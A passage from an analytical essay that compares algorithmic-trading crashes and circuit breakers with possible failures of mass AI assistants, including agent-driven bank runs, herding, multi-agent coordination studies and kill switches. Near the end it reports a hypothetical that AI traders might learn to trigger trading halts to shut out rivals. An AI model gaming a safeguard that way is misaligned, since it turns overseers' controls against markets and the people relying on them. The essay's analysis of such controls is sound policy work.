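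The CFTC came closest to supervising the programs directly with Regulation AT, which it proposed in 2015. Many automated trading firms would have had to register, test their programs and keep the source code available for inspection. Firms objected strongly to letting officials see the code without a subpoena. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in June 2020 and adopted three short principles that December. The principles require futures exchanges to have rules against disruptions from electronic trading, to check orders before executing them and to report serious disruptions. Heath Tarbert, then the CFTC's chairman, argued that detailed rules would soon be out of date.

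The European Union chose more detailed regulation. Since 2018 its MiFID II directive has required firms that trade by algorithm to test their programs, limit their orders and be able to cancel them all at once. High-frequency traders need a licence. Exchanges must be able to halt trading after sharp price moves. Firms whose programs act as market makers must also agree to quote prices for a large part of the day, but this duty lapses in extreme conditions, when other traders most need the quotes.

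### Knight Capital and the limits of the order checks

The market access rule was already in force when Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, lost control of its order system on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. On that server, the setting meant to turn on the new program activated an old, unused program instead. The old program was designed to stop once a customer's order had been filled, but the check for this no longer worked, so the program kept sending orders.

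In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. It lost over $460 million, and a rival bought it the next year. Before the market opened that day, the firm had received 97 internal emails pointing to the fault, but nobody had set them up as alerts. Knight's controls did not check its total position against a capital limit and stop its orders when it exceeded that limit.

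The single-stock pauses helped little because they did not apply in the first 15 minutes of trading and many of the affected stocks moved too gradually to trigger them. Exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, so Knight bore most of the loss. In its first case under the market access rule, the SEC fined the firm $12 million.

### When pauses caused trouble

On 24 August 2015, US shares opened sharply lower after heavy falls in China. The price bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds, according to an SEC staff study, compared with a few dozen on a normal day. Some exchange-traded funds fell by more than a third, far more than the shares they held.

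Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings, but they could not work out that value while many shares were paused or not yet open, so they held back and the funds fell further. Markets Media's *SEC Eyes Limit Up / Limit Down Tweaks* (2016) reports a speech in which Mary Jo White, then the SEC's chairman, made the general point that dealers need a working market in a fund's holdings to value the fund. Each pause was sensible for the share concerned, but together the pauses damaged the market in funds.

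The exchanges then changed how they set the first reference price of the day, because on 24 August some bands had been centred on the midpoint between offers that were far apart. If a share opens without a trade, they now use the previous day's closing price. They also improved the auctions that restart trading after a pause.

Bad data can make the safeguard fail. On 3 June 2024, a fault in the system that publishes the price bands led to trading pauses in about 40 stocks. Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive shares, worth more than $600,000 each, appeared to trade at $185.10. The exchange cancelled those trades.

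### Whether traders rush to sell before a halt

A trader who expects trading to halt may sell early for fear of being unable to sell later. If enough traders do this, the circuit breaker helps cause the halt it was meant to make less likely. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, and his colleagues modeled the effect in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. Investors in the model disagree about what shares are worth and trade to share risk. When a halt is near, the more optimistic investors want to hold fewer shares because they might be unable to sell them. The price therefore falls and becomes more volatile, which makes a halt more likely. According to MIT Sloan's account of the research, the breaker generally lowers prices.

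In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. It closed the market on 4 January and again on 7 January, the second time after less than half an hour of trading. When trading resumed after the 15-minute halt, prices were only two percentage points from the second limit, so anyone who wanted to sell had a strong reason to hurry. Regulators suspended the system the same week.

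The American breakers had their main test in March 2020, when fear of the coronavirus pandemic triggered the 7 per cent level on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. The WFE, the trade association of the world's exchanges, found that returns stabilised and selling pressure eased, on average, after these halts. It also found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before a halt, the opposite of a magnet effect.

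The association's members run the breakers, and the sample was only four halts. Three came within six minutes of the opening, including one on 16 March about a second after it, so traders had almost no time to see the limit approaching. The S&P 500 still ended that day down 12 per cent. The pandemic was a real reason for prices to fall, unlike anything that happened between 2:40 and 3:00 on 6 May 2010, and Chen questioned whether the market needed to pause so often during a "major fundamental shock".

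### Europe in 2022 and the United States in 2025

On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's systems blocked part of it and passed $189 billion to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the rest. Stockholm's main index briefly fell by about 8 per cent, and other European markets dropped too.

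The trader's screen showed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible at once, and the trader could dismiss them all together. British regulators later fined Citigroup £61.6 million for weak controls. Order checks stopped more than half of the mistaken order, which supports using them, but the case also shows the danger of letting people override warnings about their own errors. Europe has no market-wide circuit breaker like the American one, and its separate pauses for individual shares did not prevent the fall.

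In April 2025 US shares fell steeply after President Trump announced new tariffs, but never by the 7 per cent in a day that triggers the market-wide breakers. On 7 April a false report that he would pause the tariffs added more than $2 trillion to share values within minutes, and much of the gain disappeared when the White House denied it. The breakers could not have interrupted the jump, since they respond only to falls. As in the 2010 crash, many traders reacted at once to the same signal, but this time the signal was false news rather than other traders' sales.

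### The argument that finance absorbed its automated traders

This history gives sceptics of the analogy a lot of support. Automated trading already made up around half or more of US share trading by 2010, and it remained a major part of the market afterwards. The worst disruptions were over within minutes or hours. Knight and Citigroup paid heavily for their own mistakes, which gave other firms a reason to be careful. Regulators and exchanges also learned from particular failures, and better rules made some of the worst outcomes of 2010 much less likely.

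Firms in these markets also make parts of this case. The trading firm Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers* says that coordination among exchanges in March 2020 "worked exceptionally well" during regular hours. In their 2026 proposal for overnight limits, the exchanges call the price bands "proven investor protections". Optiver and the exchanges have a stake in these arrangements, and they were not writing about AI assistants.

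Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defend a broader version of the sceptical view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and think institutions will have time to adapt. The history of trading gives more support to the idea that institutions can adapt than to the idea that they will have time to do so. High-frequency trading became dominant within a few years, before regulators had a full record of who was trading.

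Some regulators have also preferred existing rules to new ones for AI. FINRA told brokers in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. In June 2025 the SEC dropped a proposal on how brokers and investment advisers use AI and predictive analytics (Seward & Kissel, 2025). The withdrawal is weak evidence that officials think existing rules are enough to prevent a crash, because the proposal mainly concerned conflicts of interest and the SEC did not rule out another proposal.

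The best reply to the sceptics is that finance already had most of the institutions it needed when trading programs arrived. Brokers needed licences, and regulators had for decades been able to ask them for customers' trading records. Shares traded on a limited number of exchanges, which could stop trading and cancel trades. Clearing houses stood between buyers and sellers and collected deposits against losses. When prices became absurd on 6 May, exchange officials could agree that same day on a common rule for cancelling trades.

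Work on some of the rules began before the crash. The market access rule had been proposed in January 2010, and the five-second pause in the E-mini was already in place. But the circuit breakers of 1988, the price bands and the repairs of 2015 all followed a failure, and none of them ends the race for speed. Remedies came faster when the systems they needed already existed. Exchanges could pause single shares within five weeks of the crash because they already controlled the computers that matched every order. The database to show regulators who had sent those orders took 14 years.

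## Whether mass AI assistants could fail in the same way

Whether AI assistants could repeat the crash of 6 May 2010 depends on how fast they act, how alike they are, how much effort they save their users and whether anyone could stop them. Bank deposits are the best test of the comparison because software can already move money within seconds, and heavy withdrawals weaken a bank, which gives its other customers a reason to withdraw their money too.

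### Why banks depend on customers who stay put

Most people rarely change banks, because comparing rates, opening an account and redirecting a salary all take time. Assistants could do this work for them. When Rory Van Loo wrote about hyper-switching in 2019, he expected assistants to transfer people's bank accounts as well as buy their groceries. McKinsey's *The end of inertia* describes a hypothetical customer who tells an assistant once to keep $1,000 in a checking account and move the rest elsewhere, which the assistant then does indefinitely.

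US checking accounts pay 0.1 per cent on average. In September 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment company Apollo, wrote in *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?* that assistants such as Meta's Muse could soon move household cash into accounts that pay between 3.3 and 5.0 per cent. A household with $10,000 would earn $320 to $490 more a year. Someone with $1,000 to spare would gain at most $49, which helps explain why so much money stays in checking accounts.

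The household's gain comes out of the bank's income. A bank that pays 0.1 per cent on the $10,000 deposit and lends the money at 6 per cent earns $590 a year before other costs. If it has to pay 4 per cent to keep the deposit, it earns $200.

Cheap deposits can also decide whether a bank survives, as Drechsler, Savov, Schnabl and Wang argue in *Banking on Uninsured Deposits* (2023). In an invented example that ignores the cost of running the accounts, a bank owes its depositors $90 and owns long-term bonds worth $100. Interest rates then rise to 4 per cent, and the bonds fall to $80 because new bonds pay more. If all the depositors left, the bank could not repay them. But if they stay and accept 0.1 per cent, the bank saves about $3.50 a year compared with borrowing at market rates. Five years of that saving are worth nearly $16 today, which is more than the $10 gap. The bank is therefore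 safe only while its depositors stay.

Assistants that demanded market rates for everyone would remove this cushion even if no one panicked. Banks could protect themselves by holding shorter-term bonds, which lose less value when rates rise, but they would need time to change what they own.

### A slow loss of deposits

Slok's title raises the possibility of a bank run, but most of what he describes is slower than a run. 金融界's *“智能体银行挤兑”要来了* (2026), a Chinese report on his note, relays his argument that banks could lose much of the low-interest deposits they lend out if every household used an agent to get the best return on its cash. As with households that switch electricity supplier, one departure does not prompt the next. If the bank raises its own rate in response, the remaining customers have a reason to stay. This feedback slows the outflow, whereas the feedback on 6 May sped up the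 selling.

Banks have lost deposits slowly before. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes the rapid growth in the late 1970s and early 1980s of money market funds, which hold short-term debt and pay close to market rates. Regulation capped interest on savings deposits at 5.25 per cent and banned it on demand deposits, so banks could not compete when inflation pushed market rates far higher. Today's banks can raise their rates to keep deposits, at the cost of some profit.

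A more recent precedent is Yu'e Bao, a money market fund that became available in China in 2013 with a single tap in an app people already had on their phones. According to *AI: The End of the Inertia Premium*, about a third of the population or more came to use it, and banks' profit margins came under pressure. Savers had already known about higher rates, but they moved their money once it became easy.

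Savers and banks that already pay high rates would gain from a repeat. One of Slok's examples is SoFi, which pays 4.5 per cent and owns a bank. Beliūnas (2026), in *The Agentic Bank Run is coming for banking's cheapest money*, argues that most of the cash would never leave the banking system, so assistants threaten banks' profits long before they threaten deposits as a whole. An individual bank could still lose deposits if its customers left. Apollo might also gain, because it competes with banks to lend to companies. Borrowers could lose if banks passed on their higher costs.

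Within days, the trade newspaper *American Banker* published a reply to Slok, *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026). The experts in the article expect technical hurdles and depositors' inertia to prevent assistants from moving everyone's deposits any time soon. The next day, Vigna (2026) conceded in *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up* that Slok might be premature, but "not that premature".

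Inertia is the weaker half of the reply, because it protects a bank well when customers have to act every time rates change, but much less when they only have to give one standing instruction. The technical hurdles are real for now. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reported that speakers at a banking conference in June said banks had not designed their fraud and identity checks for software that acts as the customer. *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that US banks were limiting agents' access by late October.

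Banks have good security reasons for these limits, but they also profit from them, because a customer whose assistant cannot log in is likely to keep earning 0.1 per cent. Van Loo had warned that companies might obstruct assistants that help customers leave.

### A sudden run

A bank run is different because customers leave out of fear that the bank will fail. To pay the first ones who leave, the bank may have to sell bonds at a loss, which leaves less for everyone else and gives them more reason to leave. The same kind of feedback loop made the 2010 crash worse.

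Bank runs can already happen quickly without AI. Datos Insights' *The Coming Epistemological Crisis Will Test Banking's Trust Infrastructure* notes that Silicon Valley Bank lost $42 billion of deposits in a single day in March 2023. Many of its customers were technology companies that shared investors and followed the same news, and most of the money was above the $250,000 per customer that US deposit insurance normally covers.

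Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned on 16 November 2026 that AI agents could make bank runs even faster. They might detect differences in interest rates or signs of trouble and move deposits automatically, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). If many agents acted together, a run could develop in minutes, according to Bot Mutiny's account of his speech, *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026). Barr was describing a possibility, but large banks have already found agents trying to act in retail accounts without any way to verify that the customer had authorised them.

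The IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) had raised a similar possibility two years earlier, suggesting that tools could instantly move deposits according to criteria the customer chooses, such as the interest rate or how safe a bank appears. Identity checks might not prevent this, because a customer could upload the documents once and let the tool open accounts. PYMNTS's *The Next Bank Run May Start With an AI Hack* adds that a worried person may pause or call the bank, while an agent may carry out its instruction without doing either.

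Deposit insurance makes a run by ordinary households less likely than these warnings imply. A family with $10,000 in an insured account loses no money if the bank fails, though it may be inconvenienced, so a well-designed assistant has little reason to withdraw the deposit. The IMF also lists diversification among the criteria a customer might set. An assistant that split $600,000 among three banks would bring all of it under the insurance limit, so the owner would no longer need to pull money out of any of them in a panic.

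The danger is greater for companies with large balances and for money that has no deposit insurance. Stablecoins, privately issued digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value such as one dollar, trade around the clock and across borders. Danielsson and Macrae (2026), in *Stablecoins are run-optimised instruments*, argue that many holders could therefore pull out together within minutes or hours, and that AI will make this worse.

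### How alike assistants would be

If assistants watch different things and reach different conclusions, their speed matters much less. Barr worried that a small group of models trained on overlapping data would respond alike to new information, though he noted that few traders yet let generative AI trade on its own. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, similarly said in a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*, that trading agents responding in the same way to the same triggers could amplify price swings in a crisis. The Bank is running simulations with other central banks to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

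At the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole conference in August, economists disagreed about the main danger. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, considered an extreme scenario in which AI agents understand people much better than people understand them. If prices fell, human traders would not know why and would hesitate to buy, so the market would lose some of the buyers who normally limit a fall. He cited the 2010 crash as a warning but thought the benefits of AI probably outweigh the risks.

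Rajan, in *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, asked whether correlated behaviour might be the greater danger. He then gave a reason to doubt it would be common. When he asked three chatbots to rewrite "Mary Had a Little Lamb" more elegantly, they produced three different verses. He also raised the possibility that AI would keep buying while people panicked.

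The nursery rhyme is weak evidence about deposits. Assistants may vary a great deal in how they write and still agree on where to put money, because a rhyme can be written well in many ways, while any model comparing interest rates of 4.5 and 0.1 per cent should find that the first is higher.

A Federal Reserve study supports Rajan's more hopeful suggestion. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of people. Each trader receives a private hint about an asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. The models relied mostly on their own hints and followed the crowd less than people had. However, instructions to maximise profit could still make them herd when following others was profitable.

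The experiment leaves out an important case, in which everyone receives the same information. Its traders start with separate hints, so those who trust their own information will often act differently from one another. Assistants that read the same published interest rates, or the same alarming headline about a bank, could all do the same thing at once without copying one another.

Small differences between agents can help when the agents need to make different choices. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that had to spread out over the available options to complete eight jobs. With a model called Sol, groups completed 6.00 jobs on average. The average fell to 5.12 when all nine agents received the same number in their instructions, and rose to 7.25 when each received a different number. Across all groups,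 agents asked for one popular option about as often with shared numbers (160 of 216 times) as with different numbers (158 of 216). The different numbers helped because they spread the choices better within each group. They did not help another model, Haiku, which picked the same option every time.

### A simulation of AI-managed savings

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) is the most detailed test of lost friction and correlated behaviour. Saurabh Kohli, an independent researcher, simulated a market of 20 large US shares in which AI agents manage part of the money. Each agent predicts which shares will do well, and many also follow a safety rule, such as selling when prices become too volatile or halving the client's holdings after a 15 per cent loss.

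Kohli compared these agents with an older kind of automated adviser that has exactly the same views but reviews each client only once every 21 trading days, on different days for different clients. The AI agents check their safety rules every day and trade immediately. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of removing the delay between reviews.

He measured how far the agents' own trading pushed the market down in the worst 1 per cent of five-day periods. This tail loss was 1.47 to 1.90 times as large with the AI agents as with the older advisers. It grew from 0.62 per cent when agents managed 1 per cent of the market to 2.16 per cent when they managed 15 per cent. The ratios are rough because each is based on three simulation runs. At a 5 per cent share, the estimate was 1.82, give or take 0.79.

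Tail losses did not rise when more of the agents used the same AI model. Replacing today's dominant provider with ten equal ones changed these losses by 0.2 per cent, well within the margin of error. An agent that prefers one share to another sells the second to buy the first, so shared opinions hardly move the market as a whole. The market falls when safety rules make many agents sell everything at the same time, whichever model they use.

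This result weakens but does not eliminate the concern of Hammond and colleagues about a few shared models. A false signal pushed the market down by 1.05 per cent when it reached only the largest provider, which had 80 per cent of the agents, and by 0.19 per cent when it reached only one of ten equal providers. Using many models limits the damage from a fault in one of them, but it does not help when a signal reaches them all.

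Kohli's model also keeps the safety rules separate from the choice of AI provider. If people let the assistant choose the rule, one popular AI model could give millions of them the same rule, and concentration among providers would matter more. A shift from one share to another is fairly harmless to the whole market, but it resembles what bankers fear most, a shift of deposits from their bank to its rivals. In the simulation, tailoring advice more to each client reduced this kind of crowding by 10 to 15 per cent, while adding providers had little measurable effect.

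The best remedies made the agents less likely to act at the same time. Giving the safety rules different settings cut tail losses by 52 per cent, spreading each trade over five days cut them by 24 per cent, and a circuit breaker that capped the agents' daily trading cut them by 35 per cent. All three together cut them by 63 per cent, with no measurable cost to clients. The breaker tripped on 14.6 per cent of days when used alone, but on only 0.7 per cent when used with the other two measures, because they had already prevented most of the rushes.

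Kohli also replayed real share prices from past crises. With agents managing a tenth of the market, the fall of early 2020 was 8.6 percentage points deeper, or 2.5 points deeper with the three remedies. The long decline of 2008 was no deeper, because the agents sold early and began to buy back before prices reached their lowest point. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, and the simulation has no outside traders who buy when prices fall too far. It also moves one day at a time, so it cannot show a crash that lasts minutes.

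### When assistants share a task

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) uses real language models to test what happens when each user has a separate agent. The researchers ran 77 scenarios with up to five leading models. The agents shared a computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. In each case, they compared the team with a single agent that served everyone.

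Teams did worse than the single agent in all four settings. With the shared computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, against 64 per cent for the single agent. Larger teams often stalled. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent.

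The group orders are closest to everyday use. Four, eight or sixteen people share a food order or a holiday booking, and one of them makes a request, such as having only a side dish. The single agent followed the request about twice as often as the teams did. The request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent committed to the order before the message reached its working context. It was acting on out-of-date information, as traders may have done on 6 May 2010 when price reports arrived late.

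The researchers reran failed orders and blocked the checkout until the agent had read its messages. With this small pause, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73 per cent of cases, compared with 46 per cent in reruns without it. Putting one agent in charge of the checkout made almost no difference.

The delays and wrong orders that result when agents stall or overlook messages do not resemble a flash crash. The largest groups also had only 52 agents, far too few to show what millions would do. The study does show that assistants can interfere with one another even when they aren't competing on speed, and that what makes a good check depends on the task.

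### What a pause for assistants would need

A circuit breaker needs a shared venue that the agents' actions pass through, a trigger that someone can measure in time, and someone with the authority to stop and restart activity. The US stock market has the equivalent of all three. Shares trade in many places, on and off the exchanges, but the price bands apply to all of them, prices are visible immediately, and fixed rules determine when trading must pause.

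Banks have some of the controls that let a stock exchange pause trading. Each bank controls its own accounts, sees withdrawals as they happen, and can delay or limit transfers. Regulators can close a failing bank, and in March 1933 President Roosevelt closed every bank in the United States for several days. But waiting a week to pay rent is harder for people than waiting five minutes to sell a share. A pause at one bank may also frighten customers of other banks.

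The SEC saw this kind of trigger work badly in money market funds, which many people use like bank accounts. From 2014, many of these funds could suspend withdrawals if their easily sold assets fell below a set level. In March 2020, investors who feared being locked in rushed to leave funds that were nearing that level. This was the same magnet effect that economists look for in share trading. The SEC abolished suspensions of this kind in 2023.

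Payment networks are a better shared venue, because transfers between many banks pass through them. Their operators limit the size of single payments, but they cannot easily tell whether an assistant ordered a payment, or whether thousands of small transfers are the start of a run. Regulators also cannot see all deposits in real time. An interviewee in Banking Dive proposed that the industry build a trial system within six months to a year and ask regulators whether it would let them see a banking crisis as it happened.

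Kohli suggests a way to measure a rush without exposing anyone's account. Each company would add up its clients' trades, and a regulator would see only the total for all companies, with a little random noise added to protect privacy. In simulations representing ten million clients, a circuit breaker that used the noisy total worked as well as one that used exact figures. The same method might work for deposits, though nobody has tried it there.

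Shopping and booking have no common venue. A ticket seller can pause its own sales and a restaurant can pause its own reservations, but nobody can pause all sales and reservations at once or has a measure that would show when to do so. Stablecoins have issuers, but the tokens are transferred on many platforms in many countries, and no single authority covers them all.

The companies that run the assistants could slow or stop them if a fault spread. In September 2026 one provider accounted for about 80 per cent of the world's chatbot use, according to figures in Kohli's paper. If assistant use were similarly concentrated, a single company could slow a large share of assistants. This concentration would make a fault easier to stop, although it would also let the fault spread more widely. However, assistants built on openly released models would keep running, and no law clearly sets out when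 a provider should stop its customers' assistants or who could order it to.

Breeden wants the Bank of England to use its simulations to explore whether agents' trading needs circuit breakers or "kill switches" for the whole market. Brunnermeier doubts that a kill switch would work once people depend on the agents. Switching them off could leave trades half finished and remove most of the market's buyers and sellers. AI traders might also learn to trigger a halt to shut out their rivals. He would keep a separate, slower market where people can still trade if the fast one fails. For household banking, the equivalent would be branches, telephone lines and staff who can still move money when the assistants are off. Banks would have to pay for these in normal times, when few customers use them.

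He also suggests requiring a person to approve actions above a certain size. If the limit is too high, agents act unchecked when it matters most, and if it is too low, people approve everything without reading it. Breeden likewise thinks a person cannot realistically check every action. A limit on large transfers to new accounts would not affect most daily payments, but it would miss a run made up of many small withdrawals.
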